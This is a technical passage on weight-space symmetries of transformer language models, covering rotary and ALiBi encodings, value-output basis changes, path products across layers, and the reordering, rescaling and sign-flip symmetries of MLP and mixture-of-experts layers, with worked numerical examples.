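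Many of these models also normalise queries and keys, which restricts A further. *WUSH-KV* finds that when each coordinate has its own gain and the gains stay fixed, the only rotation still allowed in each plane is a half turn. Swapping the plane's two query gains with each other, and its two key gains with each other, also allows a quarter turn.

### Repeated frequencies and coordinates that do not rotate

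If m planes turn at the same frequency, step 4 allows any invertible m × m matrix of complex numbers to mix them, a result given by Yao and colleagues. This matrix has 2m² free parameters, while m planes with different frequencies have 2m in total. For example, two planes that share a frequency have eight free parameters instead of four.

The standard frequencies within a head are all different, but every head uses the same set. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) shows that copies of a frequency in different heads can mix in any complex-linear way when a compressed representation combines the heads' keys. Ordinary attention doesn't allow mixing across heads, but a converter can make it possible by joining all the keys into one long vector and padding each query with zeros. The method in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) then mixes planes that rotate at the same frequency,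 applies the same mixing to the queries, and recovers exactly the same model. The mixed queries no longer have zeros in the padded places, so they don't fit back into separate heads.

Some models rotate only part of each head, which is called partial RoPE. The other coordinates have frequency zero, so any invertible matrix can mix them with each other, but not with the rotated coordinates. If a head of width 128 rotates 32 coordinates, the allowed changes have 32 + 96² = 9,248 free parameters.

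Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek's models use, depends on this difference. It stores a short compressed vector for each token and computes the keys from it with a second matrix. *TransMLA* (2025) explains how, without rotary encoding, the program can merge that matrix into W_Q and never compute the full keys. A rotation between the two matrices would prevent this, so each head has an unrotated part and a rotated part, joined end to end (*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, 2026). All heads share the rotated part of the key, so they must also share its turns and scales, but the unrotated part can change separately in each head. *QuantMLA* (2026) applies its turns and scales only to the rotated part.

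Turning full rotary encoding into partial RoPE by switching off rotation in some planes changes the model's function, because it removes the dependence on distance in those planes. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) does this to save memory and chooses which planes to keep rotating in each head. The four Llama-2-7B heads it plots rely on different frequencies.

### Distance biases and models without an encoding

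ALiBi, another way of encoding position, subtracts from each logit a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The logit becomes x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ / √d_h − c(m − n), where c is a fixed slope that differs between heads. The penalty doesn't involve the query or the key, so A can be any invertible matrix. In their abstract, Wang and Wang assign the smaller rotary group to relative encodings in general, which is too broad if they mean to include ALiBi.

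ALiBi also rules out a different change, reordering the heads, because each head has a fixed slope. If one head has a slope of 1/2 and another a slope of 1/256, a key 16 tokens back loses 8 from its logit in the first head and 0.06 in the second. Swapping the two heads' weights gives each the wrong slope. T5 learns its distance biases, so they can be swapped along with the weights. Adding a constant to all of one head's biases also leaves its attention weights the same.

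Models with no positional encoding allow the full set of changes in every head. If a model uses rotary encoding in some layers and no positional encoding in the others, the rotary layers allow fewer changes.

| Encoding | Allowed A in one head | Free parameters at width 128 | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix | 16,384 | none |
| Learned position vectors | any invertible matrix | 16,384 | the table must change with the residual basis |
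| Fixed sinusoidal vectors | any invertible matrix | 16,384 | the residual basis cannot change |
| ALiBi | any invertible matrix | 16,384 | heads with different slopes cannot swap |
| RoPE on 32 coordinates | turns and scales of 16 planes; any invertible matrix on the rest | 9,248 | the two parts cannot mix |
| RoPE on all coordinates | turns and scales of 64 planes | 128 | planes cannot swap |

### Key biases in rotary models

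The softmax cancels the key bias in an ordinary head. In a rotary head, the program adds the biases before the rotation, so the terms that contain b_K are

x_m W_Q R_(m−n) b_Kᵀ + b_Q R_(m−n) b_Kᵀ.

Both terms now depend on the key's position n, so they no longer cancel. For example, if the query and the key bias are both (1, 0) in a plane that turns by one radian per token, the bias adds 1 to the logit at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1, −0.42 at distance 2 and −0.99 at distance 3, whatever the tokens are. The key bias can thus shift attention towards certain distances, depending on the query. The second term has the same effect for every query, much like a learned distance bias.

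Deleting the key bias from a rotary model generally changes its predictions, so b_K must now be changed to b_K A⁻ᵀ along with the weights. Under partial RoPE, the entries of b_K that belong to unrotated coordinates can still take any value without affecting the predictions.

### Does a smaller group mean more functions?

Tran and colleagues also argue that, because fewer weight settings give the same function with rotary encoding, rotary attention can compute a strictly larger set of functions than attention with no encoding or a sinusoidal one. They suggest that this helps explain why rotary encoding has become so popular.

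The theorem supports counting each family's dimensions. In a head the size of GPT-2 small's, the query and key matrices have 98,304 entries. An ordinary head has 4,096 redundant parameters, which leaves 94,208 dimensions. A rotary head has only 64, which leaves 98,240, so the rotary family has about 4% more dimensions.

However, a family of functions with more dimensions does not necessarily contain one with fewer. For example, the functions abx, with a and b free, are the straight lines through the origin, and they form a one-dimensional family because one of the two parameters is redundant. The functions a + bx² form a two-dimensional family, but the only line through the origin among them is the constant zero.

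Rotary attention doesn't include ordinary attention as a special case either. An ordinary head gives a pair of vectors the same logit at every distance. A fully rotary head's logit is a sum of sines and cosines of the distance, with no constant term, so it can stay the same at every distance for all vectors only if it is always zero. Tran and colleagues prove that heads with different, nonzero logit matrices cannot cancel one another's outputs, so no sum of such rotary heads can equal an ordinary head with nonzero output.

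The comparison with sinusoidal encoding also fails because each kind of layer can compute functions that the other can't. A sinusoidal head can favour a token because it is at position 5, whereas a rotary head computes exactly the same attention logits if we move the same vectors 100 places along.

These comparisons apply to a single attention layer that can receive any vectors. In a complete model, other layers can determine positions and pass them on, so the comparisons don't show which complete models can compute more.

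The size of the group is a poor guide to expressivity in other cases too. ALiBi allows as wide a choice of A as having no encoding, but it lets a head respond to distance. Normalising queries and keys makes the group smaller and also stops longer keys from receiving more attention.

Tran and colleagues reset parts of trained models, retrain those parts from different starting points, and check whether the loss rises along the straight line between two results. These experiments don't test whether greater expressivity explains rotary encoding's popularity. Testing expressivity would require training models of the same size with different encodings and comparing how well they fit the same data. Even then, a better fit could come from the way rotary encoding represents distance, which the paper also counts among its advantages. The extra dimensions total about 580,000 across all 144 heads of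 a model the size of GPT-2 small, or half a percent of its 124 million parameters. It would be surprising if such a small gain explained the choice of encoding.

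## Value and output matrices, and their products across layers

Once a head has its attention weights, it uses them only to average value vectors. Rotary encoding turns queries and keys but leaves values alone, so the value and output matrices keep a freedom that the query and key matrices mostly lose in a rotary model. Replace W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹ W_O, where B is any invertible matrix of size d_h by d_h. The head then adds

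Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V B B⁻¹ W_O = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

to the stream, exactly as before. Each a_ij is a single number, so it doesn't matter whether B acts before or after the averaging.

For example, suppose W_O is the identity and a head gives weight 0.7 to the value (1, 0) and 0.3 to the value (0, 1), so its output is (0.7, 0.3). Let B have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the values by B changes them to (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their weighted average to (0.7, 1). Multiplying this average by B⁻¹, which has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), gives (0.7, 0.3) again.

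B needs no transpose, and we can choose it independently of A, the matrix that changes the queries and keys. Wolanowsky and colleagues let B differ in size from A, since values and keys can have different widths. In a rotary head of width 128, B has 16,384 free parameters and A has 128. If a layer multiplied each entry of the weighted average of the values by its own input-dependent gate before applying W_O, most choices of B would change the model.

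Bento and Seabra use this freedom for quantization. They learn a rotation of each value head that spreads out unusually large entries, then build it into W_V and W_O, so it costs nothing when the model runs. With weights stored in 4 bits, LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity on one stretch of 2,048 tokens was 11.16 in the original coordinates and 5.45 in the learned ones. Without quantization the two figures were 4.07 and 4.08. The method also rotates the MLP activations while the model runs, and it fine-tunes the model, so we can't credit the whole gain to the values. (Fine-tuning alone made the quantized model worse.)

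### Shared values

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one W_V, but each has its own W_O. The heads in a group must therefore use the same B, and each of their output matrices becomes B⁻¹ W_O. In a layer with 8 key-value heads of width 128, the B matrices have 131,072 free parameters in total, however many query heads there are.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that for grouped-query attention without rotary encoding, every equivalent setting of the weights close to a given one comes from one A and one B per group. The theorem requires all the matrices to have full rank and all the query-key products in the layer to differ from one another.

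The second condition matters because two heads with the same query-key product always have the same attention weights a_ij. Their combined output is Σ_j a_ij x_j (M₁ + M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are their value-output products, so only the sum M₁ + M₂ affects the output. We could halve M₁ and add the other half to M₂, provided the new M₂ still has rank at most d_h.

### The value bias

Some models add a bias b_V to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, averaging leaves this constant as it was:

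Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O + b_V W_O.

The last term is the same at every position and for every input because the attention weights sum to one, as Namazifar and colleagues also observe. We can therefore delete b_V and add b_V W_O, summed over the heads, to the layer's output bias. If we keep b_V and apply B, we must replace b_V with b_V B. In a variant of attention whose weights didn't sum to one, the term would vary with the input, so we couldn't move it into the output bias.

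*BEFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning only a model's biases, derives this equivalence to argue that training the value bias can achieve whatever training the output bias can. That holds for ordinary multi-head attention, where the stacked output matrices form a d by d matrix that is generically invertible, so some choice of value biases matches any given output bias. The claim fails for many grouped-query layers. With a residual stream of width 4,096 and 8 value heads of width 128, the value biases have only 1,024 entries in total, so they cannot reproduce most output biases.

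### Expanding two layers into paths

So far each change has stayed inside one head. To see which changes can span layers, take a model with two attention layers, no MLPs and no normalisation. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings of the tokens in the text, P_h the matrix of attention weights of head h, and M_h its value-output product. After the first layer the stream is X + Σ_h P_h X M_h. The second layer does the same to this sum, with heads that we call g. Multiplying out gives the output logits:

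```
X W_U                              direct path
+ Σ_h  P_h X M_h W_U               one head, layer 1
+ Σ_g  P_g X M_g W_U               one head, layer 2
+ Σ_g Σ_h  P_g P_h X M_h M_g W_U   two heads
```

This is the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues. The direct path involves only the current token, so it can only supply statistics about which token tends to follow which. Each two-head term behaves like an extra head, which they call a virtual attention head, with attention weights P_g P_h and value-output product M_h M_g. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, their virtual head attends to the token two places back. Two layers with 12 heads each have 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths. Twelve such layers would have 13¹² paths, or about 2 × 10¹³.

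Every row of X is a row of W_E, so for given attention weights, the output depends on the weight matrices only through the path products W_E W_U, W_E M_h W_U, W_E M_g W_U and W_E M_h M_g W_U.

The attention weights have an expansion of their own. Write C_g for the query-key product of a second-layer head. Its queries and its keys both come from a stream that the first layer has already added to, so its logits depend on four kinds of product:

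- W_E C_g W_Eᵀ, in which both sides come straight from the embedding;
- W_E M_h C_g W_Eᵀ, in which a first-layer head contributes to the query;
- W_E C_g M_hᵀ W_Eᵀ, in which a first-layer head contributes to the key;
- W_E M_h C_g M_kᵀ W_Eᵀ, in which heads h and k contribute to the query and the key.

Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, depend on the third kind of product. A first-layer head copies each token's identity one place forward. A second-layer head then attends to positions whose copied token matches the current one, and these positions hold the tokens that came next in earlier occurrences. A change to the first layer's M_h that preserved every output path but altered this product would break the induction head. In a rotary model, C_g becomes a separate matrix for each distance between tokens, and all of these matrices have to match.

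### Virtual weights

The two-head path multiplies the first head's output matrix by the second head's value matrix, giving W_O⁽¹⁾ W_V⁽²⁾. Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight because it acts like a weight matrix connecting the two layers. The virtual weights into the second head's queries and keys are W_O⁽¹⁾ W_Q⁽²⁾ and W_O⁽¹⁾ W_K⁽²⁾.

Virtual weights are useful because they don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. A change of basis S for the whole stream cancels wherever one layer reads what another has written. But the entries of a virtual weight do depend on the coordinates inside the two heads, which B₁ and B₂ can change. The products differ in what they survive:

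| Product | New coordinates inside the heads | New basis for the stream |
|---|---|---|
| W_O⁽¹⁾ W_V⁽²⁾ | becomes B₁⁻¹ W_O⁽¹⁾ W_V⁽²⁾ B₂ | unchanged |
| M₁ M₂ | unchanged | becomes S⁻¹ M₁ M₂ S |
| W_E M₁ M₂ W_U | unchanged | unchanged |

Only the last product, which maps tokens to tokens, stays the same under both changes. It is also by far the largest, with 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000, though its rank is at most d_h.

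### Changing both layers at once

The example model has two tokens, a residual stream of width 3, and one attention head of width 1 in each layer. The queries and keys don't depend on the stream's third coordinate, so its value can't affect the attention weights.

```
W_E = | 1  0  0 |        W_U = | 1  0 |
      | 0  1  0 |              | 0  1 |
                               | 0  0 |

              layer 1                 layer 2

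original      | 1  0  2 |             | 0   3   0  |
              | 0  0  0 |             | 0   0   0  |
              | 0  0  0 |             | 0   3   0  |

version B     | 1  0  4 |             | 0   3   0  |
              | 0  0  0 |             | 0   0   0  |
              | 0  0  0 |             | 0  1.5  0  |

version C     | 1  0  4 |             | 0   3   7  |
              | 0  0  0 |             | 0   0   0  |
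              | 5  0 20 |             | 0  1.5 3.5 |
```

The value-output products of both layers differ between the versions, while W_E and W_U stay the same. All three versions have these path products:

```
W_E W_U   W_E M₁ W_U   W_E M₂ W_U   W_E M₁ M₂ W_U

| 1  0 |   | 1  0 |     | 0  3 |     | 0  9 |
| 0  1 |   | 0  0 |     | 0  0 |     | 0  0 |
```

Suppose the text is just the first token, so each head attends to it with weight 1. The stream starts at (1, 0, 0) in both models. In the original model it becomes (2, 0, 2) and then (2, 12, 2), and in version C it becomes (2, 0, 4) and then (2, 12, 32). Both models output the logits 2 and 12, which equal the sum of the first rows of the four path products.

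Version B is a change of basis that doubles the third coordinate of the stream, so the first head writes twice as much there and the second head reads it at half strength. Version C is not a change of basis, because any invertible S would turn M₁ into S⁻¹ M₁ S, which has the same trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) as M₁. The trace of the first layer's matrix is 1 in the original and 21 in version C.

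### Directions that nothing reads or nothing writes

Version C relies on two facts about the third coordinate of the stream. Before the first layer, only the embedding has written to the stream, and it always leaves that coordinate at zero, so the first head can read it with any weight without changing the predictions. After the second layer, only the unembedding reads the stream, and it doesn't use the third coordinate, so the second head can write anything there.

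A direction is unwritten at a given depth if no earlier component adds anything along it, and unread if no later component responds to it. We can make later components respond in any way to an unwritten direction, or make earlier components add any amount along an unread one, without changing the predictions. A direction can be unwritten or unread at one depth but not at another. In the example, the third coordinate is both written and read between the two layers, and it accounts for two thirds of the two-head path.

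The residual stream can also be widened without changing the model's function, provided that either everything that writes to the new coordinates or every weight that reads them is set to zero. The other side can take any values. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) proves a theorem of this kind for whole transformers, with some of the new entries set to zero, and uses it to enlarge a model without losing what it has learned. All layers must be expanded together because skip connections make them share the same stream.

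Padding a vector with zeros from width d to width D lowers the root mean square of its entries, so RMSNorm divides by too small a number. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) derives a correction factor of √d/√D, which is about 0.71 when the width doubles.

Another way to widen a model is to copy coordinates. If a second coordinate always equals the first, the weights that read them can take half their input from each. The difference between the two copies is always zero, which makes it an unwritten direction, so a 90/10 split would work equally well. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) grows its transformers in roughly this way, and also adds heads. It copies a head's query, key and value weights unscaled and divides the output weights by the number of copies, so the copies attend identically and their outputs sum to the original head's output.

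### When only a change of basis is left

A model that uses every direction has no such gaps. Control theory has a similar result for linear systems. A system is minimal if no smaller one has the same behaviour, and any two minimal systems with the same behaviour differ only by an invertible change of coordinates.

The same holds for weighted automata, which are closer to transformers because they also multiply matrices along a path. A weighted automaton starts with a row vector, multiplies it by one matrix for each letter of a word, and then multiplies the result by a column vector to get a number. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) gives a short proof of a theorem that goes back to 1961. In the proof, all the row vectors that the automaton can reach form the rows of a tall matrix F, and all the column vectors that can follow form the columns of a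 wide matrix G. The product FG is a table of the automaton's outputs, so two equivalent automata have the same table. If both automata are minimal, F and G have full rank for each of them, and a factorization of the table into full-rank factors is unique up to an invertible matrix between the factors.

An automaton can apply any of its matrices at any step, any number of times, while a transformer applies each layer once, in a fixed order. *Double framed moduli spaces of quiver representations* (Armenta, Brüstle and colleagues, 2021) covers networks of linear maps with no loops, a problem taken from neural networks. If every direction at every node is both written and read, the path products determine the matrices up to one invertible map per node. For a transformer, the nodes would be the stream at each depth. A skip connection is the identity in both models, so the invertible maps before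 and after a layer must be equal, and a single map S applies to the whole stream.

Neither paper covers attention, but a short derivation extends the argument to attention-only models without normalisation. Suppose two models of width d have the same path products, head by head, and that W_E and W_U have rank d in the first model. Primes mark the second model's matrices.

1. The direct paths agree, so W_E W_U = W_E′ W_U′. This matrix has rank d, so W_E′ and W_U′ must have rank d too.
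2. Since W_U′ has rank d, there is a matrix R with W_U′ R equal to the identity. Multiplying both sides by R gives W_E′ = W_E S, with S = W_U R. S is invertible because W_E′ has rank d. Putting this back into step 1 and cancelling W_E gives W_U′ = S⁻¹ W_U.
3. For each head, W_E M W_U = W_E′ M′ W_U′ = W_E S M′ S⁻¹ W_U. Cancelling W_E on the left and W_U on the right gives M′ = S⁻¹ M S.
4. The attention paths that come straight from the embedding give W_E C W_Eᵀ = W_E S C′ Sᵀ W_Eᵀ, so C′ = S⁻¹ C (S⁻¹)ᵀ. In a rotary model this holds at every distance.

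The two models therefore differ by one change of basis for the residual stream and by changes inside the heads. The proof does not use the two-head paths. If the direct path and the one-head paths are the same in both models, so are all the longer products and the attention paths in which earlier heads contribute to the query or the key.

The rank conditions are also necessary, apart from special cases. If W_E has rank below d, the first layer's response to directions outside the embedding's span can change without affecting predictions. If W_U has rank below d, the same is true of the last layer's output in directions that the unembedding maps to zero. Learned position vectors can help meet the first condition because they are also added to the first layer's input.

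A model the size of GPT-2 small, with 50,257 tokens and a stream of width 768, meets both conditions for generic weights, but it may meet them only narrowly. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. In the other directions, W_E and W_U are small but not zero. S still exists and is unique, but in those directions computing it from rounded weights is less accurate, and a change like version C would alter the predictions only slightly.

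The derivation assumes equal path products, which is a stronger condition than equal predictions. Deriving equal path products from equal predictions is harder, because the attention weights vary with the input and mix the paths together. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) describes the equivalent weights of generic attention networks of any depth when the attention scores are not normalised, so that the outputs are polynomials in the inputs. For normalised attention, the paper proves its result for a single layer and gives a conjecture with numerical support for deeper networks.

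Models trained on small artificial tasks often fail the rank conditions by a wide margin. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers of width 64 to predict sequences over a four-token vocabulary, so W_E and W_U have rank at most 4. Schiffman then searched each network's activations for directions that were both active and relevant to the output, an approach modeled on the theory of minimal systems. Keeping only three dimensions preserved each network's accuracy, and removing those three reduced it to chance.

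The three networks used almost perpendicular sets of directions, but the activations along those directions correlated at about 0.99 after a linear change of coordinates. We would expect this if the used part of the stream is fixed up to an invertible map and the rest is nearly unconstrained. This is weaker evidence than an exact test, because the networks also contain MLPs and Schiffman compared accuracy, which can stay the same when the predicted probabilities change.

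## MLP neurons: reordering, rescaling and little else

Only an averaging step separates a head's value and output matrices, so any invertible matrix can cancel between them. In an MLP, the activation function f comes between the two matrices. Column j of W_1 holds the input weights w_j of neuron j, b_j is its bias, and row j of W_2 holds its output weights v_j. The layer computes

Σ_j f(x w_j + b_j) v_j,

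plus an output bias if it has one. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in each block. Their neurons can change places, but for generic weights none of the changes below gives them any continuous freedom.

### Why a rotation fails

Take two ReLU neurons without biases, and let W_1 and W_2 both be the identity, so that the layer only replaces negative entries with zero. Then multiply W_1 by a rotation R and W_2 by its inverse:

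```
R = |  0.6  0.8 |      R⁻¹ = | 0.6  -0.8 |
    | -0.8  0.6 |            | 0.8   0.6 |
```

| Input | Original output | Neurons after the rotation | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.6) | (0.48, 0.36) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (0.48, −0.64) |

No other choice of W_2 fixes this. To get the third output right, the first row of W_2 must be zero. To get the second output right, its second row must be (0, 1.67). With those rows, the first input gives (0, 1.33) instead of (1, 0).

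The same is true of any activation function that isn't a straight line. Suppose replacing W_1 with W_1 A multiplies the activation's output by an invertible matrix B, so that f(zA) = f(z)B for every z.

1. Suppose one column of A mixes two neurons, with coefficients p and q. The matching entry on the left is f(pz₁ + qz₂). On the right, it is a function of z₁ plus a function of z₂.
2. On the right, raising z₁ by a fixed amount changes the entry equally for every z₂. On the left, this is true only if f changes by the same amount from every starting point, which makes it a straight line.
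3. So each column of A has a single nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, these entries lie in different rows. A can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a number.

### Reordering and rescaling

Reordering the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged for every activation function, as long as the columns of W_1, the biases and the rows of W_2 all move together, because the layer then adds up the same terms in a different order. The 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small have about 10⁹³⁸¹ possible orders.

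The multipliers that work depend on f. For ReLU, f(cz) = c f(z) whenever c is positive, so we can multiply w_j and b_j by c and divide v_j by c. We have to scale the bias too. For example, if x w_j is 1 and b_j is −0.5, the neuron outputs 0.5. If we double w_j and halve v_j but leave b_j unchanged, the neuron outputs 1.5, which has the same effect as an output of 0.75 with the original v_j. A negative c fails because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives the same rules for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero.

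GELU and SiLU, the smoother functions in most language models, don't allow rescaling. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When z doubles from 1 to 2, SiLU more than doubles, from 0.731 to 1.762. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) gives a power series for SiLU that begins z/2 + z²/4. If SiLU(cz) were k SiLU(z) for every z, matching the first terms would give k = c and matching the second would give k = c², so c can only be 1. The same argument applies to GELU, whose series also has z and z² terms.

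A test that uses only large positive inputs could miss the error. When z doubles from 10 to 20, SiLU also almost exactly doubles, from 9.9995 to 20.0000.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which matrices pass through several activation functions. The table combines its results with the rules for tanh and squared ReLU, which follow from the survey by Zhao and colleagues, and with the argument above for GELU and SiLU.

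| Activation function | Multiplier for input weights and bias | Multiplier for output weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any c > 0 | 1/c |
| Squared ReLU | any c > 0 | 1/c² |
| tanh | −1 | −1 |
| Bell curve e^(−z²/2) | −1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, GELU, SiLU | only 1 | 1 |

Godfrey and colleagues considered only matrices, but biases make a few more changes possible. The sigmoids of z and −z sum to one, so we can flip the signs of a sigmoid neuron's input weights, bias and output weights without changing the network's output, if we also add the neuron's old output weights to the output bias. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) includes this case in a catalogue of equivalent neurons, compiled to recover a network's weights from its inputs and outputs.

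### Gated MLPs

Many recent models use SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, g_j for the gate and u_j for the ungated branch. It adds

SiLU(x g_j) (x u_j) v_j

to the layer's output. No activation function acts on x u_j, so we can multiply u_j by any nonzero c and divide v_j by c. Suppose the gate gives 0.731, x u_j is 3 and v_j is (2, −1). The neuron's activation is 2.19, and it writes (4.39, −2.19). With c = −2, the activation becomes −4.39 and v_j becomes (−1, 0.5), but the neuron still writes (4.39, −2.19). The sign and size of a SwiGLU activation therefore mean nothing without the output weights.

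The gate weights g_j can't be rescaled, because their output passes through SiLU. With a ReLU gate, they could be rescaled by any positive number. A SwiGLU layer the size of LLaMA-2 7B's has 11,008 neurons, each with one free scaling factor, and about 135 million weights.

Bento and Seabra point out that SiLU and the multiplication of the two branches both block rotations in a gated layer, because each acts on every entry separately. Rotating both branches and then multiplying them entry by entry doesn't give the rotated product, so a rotation would fail even if the gate had no activation function. This is why their quantization method rotates the MLP activations while the model runs, in blocks of 64 neurons, which adds 3.2 to 5.1% to the MLP's running time.

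### Flipping the signs of several neurons at once

ReLU, GELU and SiLU share a less familiar property:

f(z) − f(−z) = z.

For ReLU, SiLU and GELU, subtracting the activation at −z from the activation at z gives exactly z. With ReLU, one of the two terms is always zero and the other gives z. With SiLU, the difference is z multiplied by the sum of the sigmoids of z and −z, and that sum is one. GELU works the same way, with normal probabilities in place of the sigmoids. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also gives the identity as exact for all three. It holds for the tanh approximation of GELU used in GPT-2 as well, because the tanh term changes sign with z.

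Now flip the signs of a neuron's input weights and bias, and keep its output weights. Its contribution changes from f(z)v_j to f(−z)v_j, which is f(z)v_j − z v_j. If we flip a whole set of neurons, the layer's output changes by

−x (Σ_j w_j v_j) − Σ_j b_j v_j,

where the sums run over the flipped neurons and w_j v_j, a column times a row, is a d by d matrix. If these matrices add up to zero, only the constant second term remains, and we can add Σ_j b_j v_j to the output bias to cancel it. In a layer without an output bias, this sum must be zero too.

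Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give an example with three ReLU neurons and a single number x as input:

| Neuron | Input weight and bias | Flipped | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1 |

The input weights times the output weights sum to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the biases times the output weights sum to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Both versions compute a tent that rises from zero at x = −1 to one at x = 0 and falls back to zero at x = 1. At x = 0.5, the first version computes 1.5 − 1 + 0, with neurons 1 and 2 active, while the flipped version computes 0 + 0 + 0.5, with only neuron 3 active. Reordering and positive rescaling can't turn one version into the other, because every input weight is positive in one and negative in the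 other. Neither version has a spare neuron, because the tent has three corners and each neuron can produce only one.

With SiLU instead of ReLU, the same six sets of numbers give a smooth bump, and the two versions still give identical outputs (both 0.415 at x = 0.5).

Such a flip is unlikely to be possible in a trained model. In GPT-2 small, the condition on the matrices consists of 589,824 equations. A set of up to 768 neurons with linearly independent input weights satisfies them only if every output weight is zero. Larger sets can satisfy them with nonzero output weights, but the weight settings that do so have measure zero. Since 3,072 neurons have finitely many subsets, generic weights satisfy the equations for none of them.

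In a SwiGLU layer, flipping the signs of some neurons' gate vectors g_j leaves the quadratic term Σ_j (x g_j)(x u_j) v_j. This term vanishes at every x only if one symmetric d by d matrix is zero for each of the d output coordinates, which gives about 34 billion equations at a width of 4,096.

### Duplicate and silent neurons

If two neurons have the same input weights and bias, we can move output weight from one to the other without changing the layer's output. We can do the same, after adjusting for scale, with two ReLU neurons if one's input weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's. If several neurons have the same input weights and bias and their output weights sum to zero, the group contributes nothing, so we can change its shared input weights freely. A neuron whose input weights are all zero adds a constant, which the output bias can absorb. Two neurons with opposite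 input weights and biases can together supply the linear term left over from a sign flip, so a layer with spare neurons allows some sign flips that would otherwise change its output.

Theiss and colleagues give an exact test for whether changes of all these kinds can turn one ReLU network with a single hidden layer into another. They write ReLU(z) as |z|/2 + z/2, where the first term creates a fold in the function along the surface where z is zero and the second is linear. The changes can turn one network into the other if and only if both have the same total fold along every such surface and the same total linear part, including constants. Reordering, rescaling and sign flips don't change a neuron's fold, whose size is the length of the vector (w_j, b_j) times v_j.

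Duplicates and cancelling groups depend on exact equalities between weights, so generic weights have neither. ReLU neurons that never fire don't require such equalities. RMSNorm produces a vector of length at most √d, then multiplies each coordinate by a gain before the vector enters the MLP. If a neuron's input weights have length 1 after we fold in the gains, any bias below −√d (about −27.7 in a model of width 768) keeps it from firing on any input. This remains true after any small enough change to its weights, so the weights that give such neurons form a set of positive measure. The output weights of these neurons can take any values, and their input weights can take any values that keep them from firing.

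A bias above 27.7 keeps the same neuron active on every input, which makes it linear. We can mix several such neurons using any invertible matrix close enough to the identity to keep them all active. A theorem that reordering and rescaling are the only possible changes must therefore exclude such cases by assumption.

A GELU or SiLU neuron with a negative input rarely outputs exactly zero. For an input of −5, SiLU gives −0.033 and GELU gives about −0.0000014. Changing the output weights of such a neuron therefore changes the model, though sometimes by too little to notice.

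Networks with several ReLU layers can have further symmetries. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes one that exists only when the second-layer neurons are active only where a particular first-layer neuron is linear, so the boundary where that neuron switches on or off has no effect on the output. A small change to the first-layer neuron's bias then moves this hidden boundary, and a shift in the second layer's biases compensates exactly. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that suitable architectures also have a positive-measure set of weights with no such extra symmetries. Neither result transfers directly to transformers, whose MLPs also have skip connections, normalisation and attention between them.

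### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with several, called experts. A router computes a score x r_i + β_i for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for the experts' outputs. Most large models of this kind run only the k experts with the highest scores.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, describe two changes that preserve such a layer:

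- The experts can change places if their router weights and biases move with them.
- We can add the same vector to every r_i and the same number to every β_i. This adds the same amount to all the scores for a given input, which changes neither their order nor the softmax.

The second change depends on the router using a softmax. If the router instead applied a sigmoid to each score and divided each output by the sum of the outputs, scores of 2 and 1 would give weights of 0.546 and 0.454. Adding 5 to both scores would then make both weights almost exactly 0.5.

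A shared expert that runs on every input can't swap places with the other experts. When two experts' scores are tied and the program picks the lower-numbered one, reordering can change which expert runs, so Tran and colleagues exclude ties.

They prove that the router allows no other changes if every expert runs on every input, the experts compute different functions, and the differences between the router vectors are all distinct. When only the top k experts run, with k above 1, they need stronger assumptions, including that any two experts differ on a dense set of inputs. Two ReLU experts can easily violate this assumption, because both may output zero throughout some region. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an expert's output on inputs that the router never sends to it doesn't affect the model's predictions.

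With k = 1 and a softmax over only the chosen expert's score, that expert's output is always multiplied by one. All the router's weights and biases can therefore be multiplied by the same positive number without changing any prediction. This is no longer true if the router applies the softmax to all the scores before choosing, because the multiplier on the chosen expert's output then depends on the scale of the scores.

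The theorems treat each expert as a black box, but each is an MLP whose neurons can be reordered and, depending on the activation function, rescaled. Neurons can't move from one expert to another, because the router multiplies each expert's output by a different weight.

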